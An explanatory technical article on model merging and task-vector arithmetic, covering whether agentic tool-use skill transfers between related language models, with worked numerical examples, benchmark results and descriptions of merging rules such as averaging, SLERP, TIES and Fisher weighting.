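# Transferring agentic skill between language models by weight merging and task-vector arithmetic

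## What are task vectors, model merging and agentic skill?

Model merging means building one neural network from the weights of two or more others. A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If models have the same layout, researchers can subtract a second model's weights from the first's, scale the difference and add it to a third model. The third model often picks up part of what the first had learned. Since 2022, researchers have used this method to move chat behaviour, refusals and mathematical reasoning between models. Whether it also transfers agentic skill, the ability to pursue a task over several steps with tools, is a newer question and harder to test.

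### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The weights saved at that point are the base model, the shared starting point for later versions.

Two kinds of further training matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example outputs and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, used both to train models to buy a product that fits a written request in a simulated online shop. They collected more than 1,600 human demonstrations for the models to imitate. For RL, a program computed the reward by comparing the type, attributes, options and price of the purchased item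 with the request. Developers often run the two in sequence. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools over several turns, compares its method with a baseline of SFT followed by RL. Meta made Llama 2 Chat from Llama 2 by SFT and then RL from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's preferences.

Either way the outcome is the same list of numbers with different values. The arithmetic needs nothing else.

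### The arithmetic

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the base model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference, with one number for every parameter:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The fine-tuned model is the donor. The model that receives the vector is the recipient, and the edited model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{recipient}} + \lambda\tau$$

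where $\lambda$, the merging coefficient, sets how strongly to apply the change. If the recipient is the base model itself and $\lambda = 1$, the sum simply gives back the donor. The interesting case is a recipient that has had some training of its own. Here is one with three parameters instead of billions:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Donor, fine-tuned on tool use | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.60 |
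| Task vector (donor minus base) | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Recipient, further trained on Chinese | 0.40 | −0.90 | 2.10 |
| Edited model, λ = 1 | 0.60 | −0.90 | 1.70 |
| Edited model, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 1.90 |

Only the Chinese training changed the second parameter, and the edit does not alter it, so there is no conflict there. The donor's training and the recipient's moved the other two parameters in opposite directions, and the edited model has values that neither training run produced. When such conflicts reduce the model's skill, the loss is called interference, and merging rules such as TIES and DARE are designed to limit it. A network is also not a linear function of its weights, so adding weights is not guaranteed to add abilities, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

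Most merges are training-free, meaning they involve no gradient updates, the small corrections that improve a model during training. They may still involve running a little data through the models to measure their internal signals. A learned merge is a form of training because it uses gradient descent to set the coefficients.

### From task arithmetic to the chat vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic under that name in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Their best results for addition came from image models. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on eight classification tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. On average, the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model combining all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

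Task vectors can also be subtracted to reduce a behavior. Training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments produced a task vector, and subtracting it from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude changed neither number, so the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

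Adding task vectors helped language models much less. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public checkpoints for vectors that would help T5, a text model, on four classification tasks, but the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6. This is weak evidence that whole skills can be moved between language models. In the image experiments, vectors from different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and the researchers speculated that this lets the vectors add up with little interference. They chose the coefficient using held-out data, and every experiment combined models that shared an architecture and a pretrained starting point.

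Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, wanted a chat model in Traditional Chinese but could not obtain the human-feedback data behind Llama 2 Chat. So they continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, subtracted Llama 2 from Llama 2 Chat, and added the difference, the chat vector, to the Chinese model without scaling it. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers generated by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation data. They also tried applying the Chinese training directly to Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 gave each answer to 80 translated questions a score out of ten, and an automatic judge counted unsafe answers to 200 prompts in each of several categories.

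| Model | Grade | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Llama 2, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Chinese Llama 2 + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Chinese Llama 2, fine-tuned, + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% |

Adding the vector at the end worked better than starting from the chat model, probably because the Chinese training made Llama 2 Chat lose some of what it had learned. In a result relevant to agents, the fine-tuned model with the chat vector could recall in a later turn a phrase the user had asked it to remember, even though the fine-tuning data held only single exchanges. This was a case study of one conversation, so it is weak evidence at most.

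The results were sensitive to the coefficient. On Chinese-LLaMA, another team's model, the full chat vector earned a grade of 7.07, but only 20.9% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the coefficient raised that share to 99.9%, but the grade fell to 4.61 and the share of unsafe answers on insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half strength worked well only on a version that had already had ordinary fine-tuning in Chinese. The same vector can evidently contain both a wanted skill and an unwanted habit, here answering in English, and a single coefficient scales both. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on automatic grading and had no RL-trained Chinese model to compare with.

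Researchers have since applied this method to reasoning. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a version fine-tuned on chains of reasoning, and added the difference to a related Japanese model. On 30 competition problems in Japanese, that model's score rose from 4 correct answers to 10, which suggests that the added weights helped. s1-32B itself got 9, but the one-answer gap is not meaningful because the evaluation used a single run and accepted any response containing the right number.

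### What counts as agentic skill

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It reasons about where the task stands, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its usual form. At step $t$, the model uses the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, to choose the action $a_t$. *ReAct* also let the model write a "thought", which is text that has no effect on the environment but stays in the context and informs later steps. Its question-answering agent could also search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. *SemaClaw* (2026) still presents this design as the foundation of agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

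Part of the skill of running this loop is stored in the model's weights, so merging might transfer it. When Yao and colleagues prompted the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM with examples of the loop, the models did worse than with three simpler prompting methods. After SFT on 3,000 successful trajectories (complete records of thoughts, actions and observations), the loop became the best of the four methods, and the smaller model outperformed the larger one prompted with any of them. The SFT stored the behaviour in the weights, and that training has a task vector. Merging cannot transfer the software that executes the model's calls and returns the results, because that software is outside the weights.

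A model that formats tool calls well can still fail at long tasks, so it is easy to overrate. A single call is correct if it names the right function and supplies valid arguments. A long task requires many good decisions in a row, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without error only 36% of the time. Long tasks also produce failures that a test of one call would miss, such as endlessly repeating the same thought and action. This repetition was among the reasoning errors that made up 47% of a sample of the ReAct agent's failures, while unhelpful search results made up another 23%. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

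Agentic skill also requires reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring it with pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. With $c$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate for one task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely.

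These differences affect how to interpret merging results. For instance, *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) measures tool use by parsing each function call and matching its structure. A good result is evidence that the merged model writes valid calls, but much weaker evidence that it can finish a task.

### The benchmarks

Eight tests recur in work on agents and on merging:

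- BFCL checks function calls, mostly one at a time. Version 3, by the count in *LoopTool* (2025), has 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases, and for multi-turn cases it also compares the state of the simulated system after each turn.
- ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built from 16,464 real web APIs (interfaces through which programs call a service), uses ChatGPT to judge whether an attempt succeeded.
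- τ-bench puts the agent in customer service, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, a simulated customer and a written policy; the final database must match the one correct outcome. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the customer can call tools too.
- WebShop has 1.18 million products and 12,087 shopping requests, and gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements.
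- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turns six types of household chore into text games, with separate tests in familiar and unfamiliar rooms.
- AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps. Its 750 tasks, according to *ProST* (2025), take 9.8 API calls on average, and a program checks the final state of the database.
- GAIA poses 466 questions for a general assistant; *GAIA* (2023) grades their difficulty by the number of steps and tools that human annotators needed.
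- SWE-bench Verified asks for a patch that fixes a real software issue. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified* page puts it at 500 tasks from 12 Python projects.

A score on any of these benchmarks needs a date and a version. *StableToolBench* (2024) found that only 44.4% of ToolBench's APIs still worked, and one model's reported pass rate of 57.0 fell to 34.0 in a rerun. BFCL's version 4 takes 40% of its overall score from agentic tasks and 30% from multi-turn ones, according to EvalScope's documentation, so results on the single-turn subsets alone don't measure the same thing as the overall score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). OpenAI had already dropped the test in February, calling it "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An old benchmark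 can still be used to compare a merged model with its donor and recipient, provided all three are run in the same set-up.

### Another kind of vector, and a problem for oversight

Some researchers also use "task vector" for a direction in a model's activations, the temporary values a network computes as it processes a text, rather than in its weights. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one such direction, a "tool-call vector". The researchers compared the internal state of Qwen3-8B on pairs of prompts that differed by one verb, where "write" led to a tool call and "discuss" to a text reply, and averaged the differences at one layer. Adding this average at decision points in τ²-bench conversations converted 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, while a random vector of equal size converted none. The effect ends when the experimenter stops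 adding the vector, whereas a task vector added to the weights is permanent once someone saves the edited file.

Adding a task vector changes a model's weights permanently without a training run, which makes oversight harder. Before any fine-tuning, the complete training logs of Huang and colleagues' Chinese model would have shown next-token prediction on news, Wikipedia and government reports, with no human ratings or refusal training. Yet once the chat vector was added, the model declined improper requests because of training Meta had done on another model. The transfer took one subtraction and one addition per parameter and left no trace in those logs. If agentic skill can also be transferred by addition, the records of a model's last training run may not show where the skill came from.

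## How closely related must two models be for their weights to combine?

Huang and colleagues could add Meta's chat vector to their Chinese model because both had started from Llama 2. Adding it to a model of the same size and layout that another company had trained from scratch would probably have produced a useless model. This is because of how training arranges a network's neurons, which also suggests how far two related models can diverge before addition stops working.

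### Why addition works between relatives

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its errors on some set of data. Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually end up close enough that every model on the straight line between them also has a low loss. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, state it for two sets of weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ in roughly this form:

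$$\mathcal{L}\big(t\,\theta_A + (1-t)\,\theta_B\big) \le \max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A), \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big) + \epsilon, \quad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $t$ is the position on the line and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Mixing the two models in any proportion gives a model about as good as the worse of the two, or better.

Linear mode connectivity concerns averages of two models' weights, but task arithmetic moves further from the base model than the average. Let the donor be $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$ and the recipient $\theta_{\text{base}} + \rho$. Their average is $\theta_{\text{base}} + (\tau + \rho)/2$. Adding the donor's whole task vector to the recipient gives $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + \rho$, which lies in the same direction from the base but twice as far away. Linear mode connectivity therefore makes it plausible that addition will work but doesn't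 guarantee it. Zbeeb and colleagues assume that the property holds for their models and do not measure it.

### Why it fails between strangers

A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Let it compute

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

In network A below, the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value of $x$. Network B is the same network with its two neurons swapped.

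| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $f(3)$ | $f(-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network B (A with neurons swapped) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, fine-tuned to double positive inputs | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| B + A's task vector | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B + A's task vector, swapped first | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

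Models A and B give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a model that always outputs zero. Adding A's task vector to B changes the wrong neuron, so B doubles its output for negative inputs. Swapping the entries of the task vector before adding it fixes this.

The same freedom exists in every layer of a large network. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the neurons of layer $\ell$, then changing the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to

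$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

leaves the network's output as it was. Ten neurons already allow 3.6 million orderings, and two networks trained from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same one. Fine-tuning starts after the neurons have taken on their roles and usually changes the weights too little to rearrange them.

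Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, trained two image models from scratch on the same pictures, with different starting weights. The loss along the straight line between the two models' weights was consistently lower when they first reordered one model's neurons to match the other's.

### What the arithmetic requires

Adding or subtracting two models' weights matches each number in one model with a number in the other, so the models must have the same architecture, including the same layers and tensor shapes (the dimensions of each block of weights). They also need compatible tokenizers, the components that split text into numbered tokens. A model stores one row of weights per token number, so if number 500 means "cat" in the donor and "run" in the recipient, the addition applies the donor's change for "cat" to the recipient's weights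 for "run".

These conditions rule out most pairs of models. Oguchi and colleagues found only one set of base, donor and Japanese recipient models that shared an architecture. Meeting the conditions only makes it possible to add the weights. Networks A and B have identical shapes, but adding A's vector to B still goes wrong. For this reason, Zbeeb and colleagues add that the models should ideally come from the same family of pretrained checkpoints.

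### Models with the same base

Zbeeb and colleagues worked with close relatives, two public versions of Qwen2.5 that shared their initial weights and had both trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One had gone through SFT. The other had gone through GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of RL that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The "reasoning vector" is the difference between them:

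$$v = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}} = \tau_{\text{GRPO}} - \tau_{\text{SFT}}$$

The base cancels out, and the researchers hoped that whatever both models had learned about the data would cancel too, leaving what RL contributed. They added $v$ at full strength to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general chat version. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and BigBenchHard is a set of logic and tracking puzzles.

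| Accuracy, % | Recipient | + vector | + vector and "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval, 1.5B | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval, 7B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| BigBenchHard, 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| BigBenchHard, 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, come from the last column. The recipient never received the extra prompt, so the fair comparison is with the middle column, where the gain is 2.6 points, which is small for a single run. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 46% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the unmodified recipient scored 45.7 in another of the paper's comparisons. The gain on BigBenchHard is larger but hard to interpret. Guessing on the three multiple-choice tasks alone would give about 11% overall, so the recipient,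 at 6.7%, probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

Subtracting the vector lowered the small model's GSM8K score to 33.4%, even with the prompt. The drop is too large to be noise, but damaging a network is easy, and the researchers report no comparison with a random vector of the same size. The small but consistent gains from adding the vector are better evidence. The vector alone helped on nine of ten combinations of benchmark and model size, and it also raised scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points on versions of GSM8K with harder numbers, added noise or shuffled sentences.

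### A base that was pretrained further

A recipient can also differ from the shared base because of further pretraining, as Huang and colleagues' Chinese model did. Oguchi and colleagues' Japanese recipient was a Qwen2.5 model trained further on Japanese data. As they raised the merging coefficient, its score on the 30 Japanese problems rose to 6 at 0.25, 7 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.75, with no further gain at full strength. Its score on the English originals rose from 7 to 16, compared with 14 for the donor. Thirty problems is a small sample, but a steady rise in both languages is more convincing than one good score.

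Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) included tool use in a similar test in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document whose contents were new to it, then added the task vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat version. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Score | 8B Instruct | 8B pretrained further + vector | 70B Instruct | 70B pretrained further + vector |
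|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the new document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |

The merged models kept the new facts and followed instructions slightly better than the originals. Function calling fell more than any other benchmark at both sizes, by 11.4 points for the small model, so a good average score doesn't guarantee that tool use survived. Cao and colleagues attribute the declines to imperfect transfer, differences in evaluation, or the way they ended the extra pretraining. Function calling may also be more sensitive than multiple-choice questions to small changes in the weights, because a call has to be exactly right to count.

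### An older and a newer release

When a developer updates a base model, reusing the old fine-tuning would save a lot of training. Cao and colleagues added the task vector of Llama 3 Instruct to the newer Llama 3.1 base. API-Bank is a second test of tool calls.

| Tool-use score | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct (donor) | Llama 3.1 base + vector | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 8B | – | 60.1 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
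| BFCL, 70B | – | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| API-Bank, 8B | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| API-Bank, 70B | 13.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |

The merged model calls tools about as well as the donor did. Merging takes no training, yet the 70B version reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average score across all benchmarks. But on API-Bank the 8B version is 30 points behind Llama 3.1 Instruct, because the older vector lacks something that Meta's later fine-tuning added.

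Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, ran the transfer in both directions and again found that the result depended on the donor. The two 8B base models score 17.3 and 19.3 on the MATH competition problems. Adding the new vector to the old base gave 44.7, while adding the old vector to the new base gave 29.9.

Changes learned through RL also transferred between the releases. The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 models from Llama 3.1 in three successive stages: SFT, training on preferred and rejected answers, and RL with rewards that a program can verify. Lin and colleagues computed a vector after each stage and added it to Llama 3.0. Llama 3.0's GSM8K score rose from 55.6 to 71.8, 81.1 and 85.1 respectively, always within five points of the donor's score. The recipient did not improve where it already outscored the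 donor. On a Sinhala exam, Llama 3.0 Instruct fine-tuned on Sinhala scored 29.0, and adding its vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct lowered that model's score from 33.0 to 32.3.

Cao and colleagues proposed predicting a merged model's score by taking the new base's score and adding the improvement that fine-tuning gave the old base. This formula explained over 99% of the variation across more than 500 scores per model size, but it can still be badly wrong about a single skill. For the 70B model on API-Bank, it gives 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6, while the merged model scored 82.9.

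These two Llama releases evidently behave like closely related models. To find out how close models have to be, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developer published checkpoints from partway through pretraining. They took three from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from the second, which used higher-quality and more technical data. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 maths examples and transferred the resulting task vectors between them. Each column below is a recipient checkpoint, and the scores are for GSM8K.

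| | Stage 1, 300K steps | Stage 1, 600K | Stage 1, 929K (end) | Stage 2, 6K | Stage 2, 12K (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + vector from stage 1, 300K | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + vector from stage 1, 600K | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + vector from stage 1, 929K | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + vector from stage 2, 6K | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
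| + vector from stage 2, 12K | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

When fine-tuning vectors were swapped between the two second-stage checkpoints, the later checkpoint scored 1.6 points higher than with its own fine-tuning, and the earlier one scored 2.8 points lower. A vector from early in the first stage cut the final checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 19.6. All five checkpoints come from a single training run, so even models with a common origin have to be near each other for the transfer to work.

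Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, but they infer the connection from these scores and did not measure the loss along the line between any two models. Linear connectivity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain why the vector from the end of stage 1 raised the next checkpoint from 64.5 to 68.6 while the reverse transfer lowered the score from 24.4 to 22.6. Lin and colleagues suggest that a recipient has to be capable enough before it can benefit.

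Another of their results fits that idea. Adding the vector from the finished OLMo 2 Instruct to the checkpoint at the end of stage 1 raised IFEval from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the donor's 75.6. GSM8K rose only to 40.2, against the donor's 85.3. The vector apparently transferred the ability to follow instructions but not the maths that the donor's base had learned in its second stage of pretraining. Similarly, the format of an agent's tool calls is probably easier to transfer than the knowledge needed to choose the right call.

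### Separate pretraining, other sizes and other families

A developer can also train a new release from scratch with the old architecture, which makes the neuron order arbitrary again. Rinaldi and colleagues studied this with two versions of CLIP that had the same architecture but different pretraining. Adding a task vector unchanged lowered the recipient's scores by 7.6 points on satellite images and 22.0 points on photographs of house numbers. Their method, TransFusion, first matches the attention heads of the two models, then the neurons within each pair of heads, using only the weights. With this matching, the task vector raised the scores by 5.0 and 3.6 points instead. This supports the permutation explanation, but the gains are small compared with the gap between the recipient, which started below 50% on both tasks, and the fine-tuned donors, which scored well above 95%.

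Methods that look at data recover more. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) introduced GradFix, which computes gradients on the recipient from a few labelled examples and uses their signs to filter the task vector. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, avoid gradients. Their method, THESEUS, runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations $H_A$ and $H_B$ of each layer. It then finds the rotation $T$ that brings $H_A T$ closest to $H_B$, once for the layer's inputs and once for its outputs, and applies both rotations to the task vector:

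$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^\top \, \tau_A \, T_{\text{in}}$$

Swapping neurons, as in the two-neuron example, is the special case in which $T$ only reorders them. Because $T$ can be rectangular, the two models can differ in width.

They compared the methods on eight image tasks, again with two versions of CLIP that differed only in pretraining. Fine-tuning the recipient improved average accuracy by 32.0 points. Plain addition gained 0.3 points and TransFusion 1.1, while GradFix gained 13.4 and THESEUS 15.2 using 20 examples per class. Plain addition did damage in the earlier experiment but looks harmless here, probably because this experiment searched for the best coefficient instead of fixing it at 1, and a small enough coefficient barely changes the recipient.

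When the two models differed in size, THESEUS recovered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning, whether the recipient was only wider or both wider and deeper. For text, Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors from a 3-billion-parameter T5 to a smaller T5, froze the resulting model, and trained a new classifier on top of it. With 20 batches of data, the transferred vector raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the gain shrank to 3.9 points, so the method helps most when data is scarce. None of these experiments involved chat models or tools.

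Merging without training gives even weaker results between large language models of different sizes. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mostly merged 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones. It matched neurons and layers whose activations were correlated, then blended the larger model's weights, rather than a task vector, into the smaller model's most active neurons. This raised the score on humanities questions in Malay from 42.3 to 46.2 and an Indonesian average from 38.4 to 39.2, but a medical average barely changed, from 46.3 to 46.2.

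Most of the best scores in *Transport and Merge* come after a further step called adaptation, which freezes the blended part and trains the recipient's other weights. This amounts to fine-tuning from an unusual starting point. After adaptation, the Malay score was 48.8 with the larger source model and 47.7 with a 1-billion-parameter source no larger than the recipient. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the larger model's knowledge, and much of it may well have come from the training step. Cui and colleagues report, however, that their full method beats ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

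*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes transfer between families, in one case from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The transfer happens entirely through training. The source model supplies example answers, and the researchers train the recipient on them by SFT and then on preferences between answers. They then subtract the recipient's old weights from its new ones and compress the difference into a "SkillPack". In the Qwen-to-Llama case, the SkillPack is a task vector of Llama 3.1 that includes none of Qwen's weights, and adding it back to Llama 3.1 works because donor and recipient share a base.

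## How do the standard merging rules work?

A merging rule is a formula that combines the task vectors of two or more donors with the same base into one. The most widely used rules date from 2021 to 2023, and four parameters are enough to show how they differ. In the table below, the first parameter changed only in donor A, the second changed only in donor B, the third increased in both, and the fourth moved in opposite directions.

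| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Task vector B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum (task arithmetic, λ = 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SLERP, halfway | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| TIES, keeping half of each vector | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DARE (p = 0.5), then sum, one random draw | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
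| DARE (p = 0.5), then sum, another draw | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Real changes are much smaller. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that SFT usually changes a parameter by less than 0.002.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

Uniform averaging takes the mean of the models' weights. When all $n$ models share a base, this is the same as adding the mean of their task vectors to it:

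$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

*Model soups* (2022) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned with different settings, and the averaged model was often better than the best single model. A variant, the greedy soup, adds one model at a time and keeps it only if the score on held-out data improves.

Averaging is riskier when the donors learned different tasks, because it shrinks every update that only one of them made. A's change of 0.8 to the first parameter falls to 0.4, and with ten donors it would fall to 0.08. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* calls this signal dilution. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging models for two different tasks lost about 10% of their performance, while task arithmetic lost almost none.

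Task arithmetic with several donors adds up the task vectors and scales the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ gives the uniform average, so the two rules differ only in strength. At $\lambda = 1$, the first two updates are kept in full, but the third parameter rises by 0.6, more than in either donor. A smaller $\lambda$ corrects that but again shrinks the first two updates. In the fourth parameter, the opposing changes mostly cancel at any $\lambda$. Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on held-out data, which finds the best compromise for the whole model but still applies the same $\lambda$ to every parameter. For this reason, RAM, a newer rule for agents trained by RL, handles updates made by a single donor separately.

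The sum can also include negative terms. Ilharco and colleagues wanted to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They started with the task vector of a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews, then added the difference between two vectors from ordinary text prediction, one trained on Yelp text and the other on Amazon text:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, labels}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, labels}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

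For T5-base, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% with the Amazon training alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for a model trained on Yelp labels. The labelled vector and the two text vectors had separate coefficients.

### SLERP

The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of their lengths. A and B have lengths of about 0.92 and 0.94, but their average has a length of 0.59. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) avoids this by following an arc between the two vectors instead of a straight line. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the formula as

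$$\text{SLERP}(u, v; t) = \frac{u\,\sin((1-t)\phi) + v\,\sin(t\phi)}{\sin \phi}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two vectors, $\phi$ is the angle between them, and $t$ is the position along the arc, from 0 to 1. Halfway between A and B, the result has a length of 0.93. Song and Zheng describe the length as constant along the arc, but this is only true if both inputs have the same length.

SLERP merges only two models at a time and does not resolve conflicts between individual parameters. At the halfway point its two coefficients are equal, so its result in the example is the sum multiplied by 0.78.

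SLERP is usually applied to the models' full weights, one layer at a time, rather than to their task vectors. This matters a lot because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that two models with the same base point in almost the same direction. As the angle $\phi$ between them approaches zero, SLERP becomes ordinary linear interpolation, so it should give nearly the same result as a plain average for such models. Song and Zheng find that SLERP's benefits fade when models have strong linear mode connectivity.

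### Fisher-weighted averaging

A parameter may matter a great deal to one model and hardly at all to another. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, weight each model's value for parameter $j$ by an estimate of its importance, $F_i^{(j)}$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_i F_i^{(j)}\,\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i F_i^{(j)}}$$

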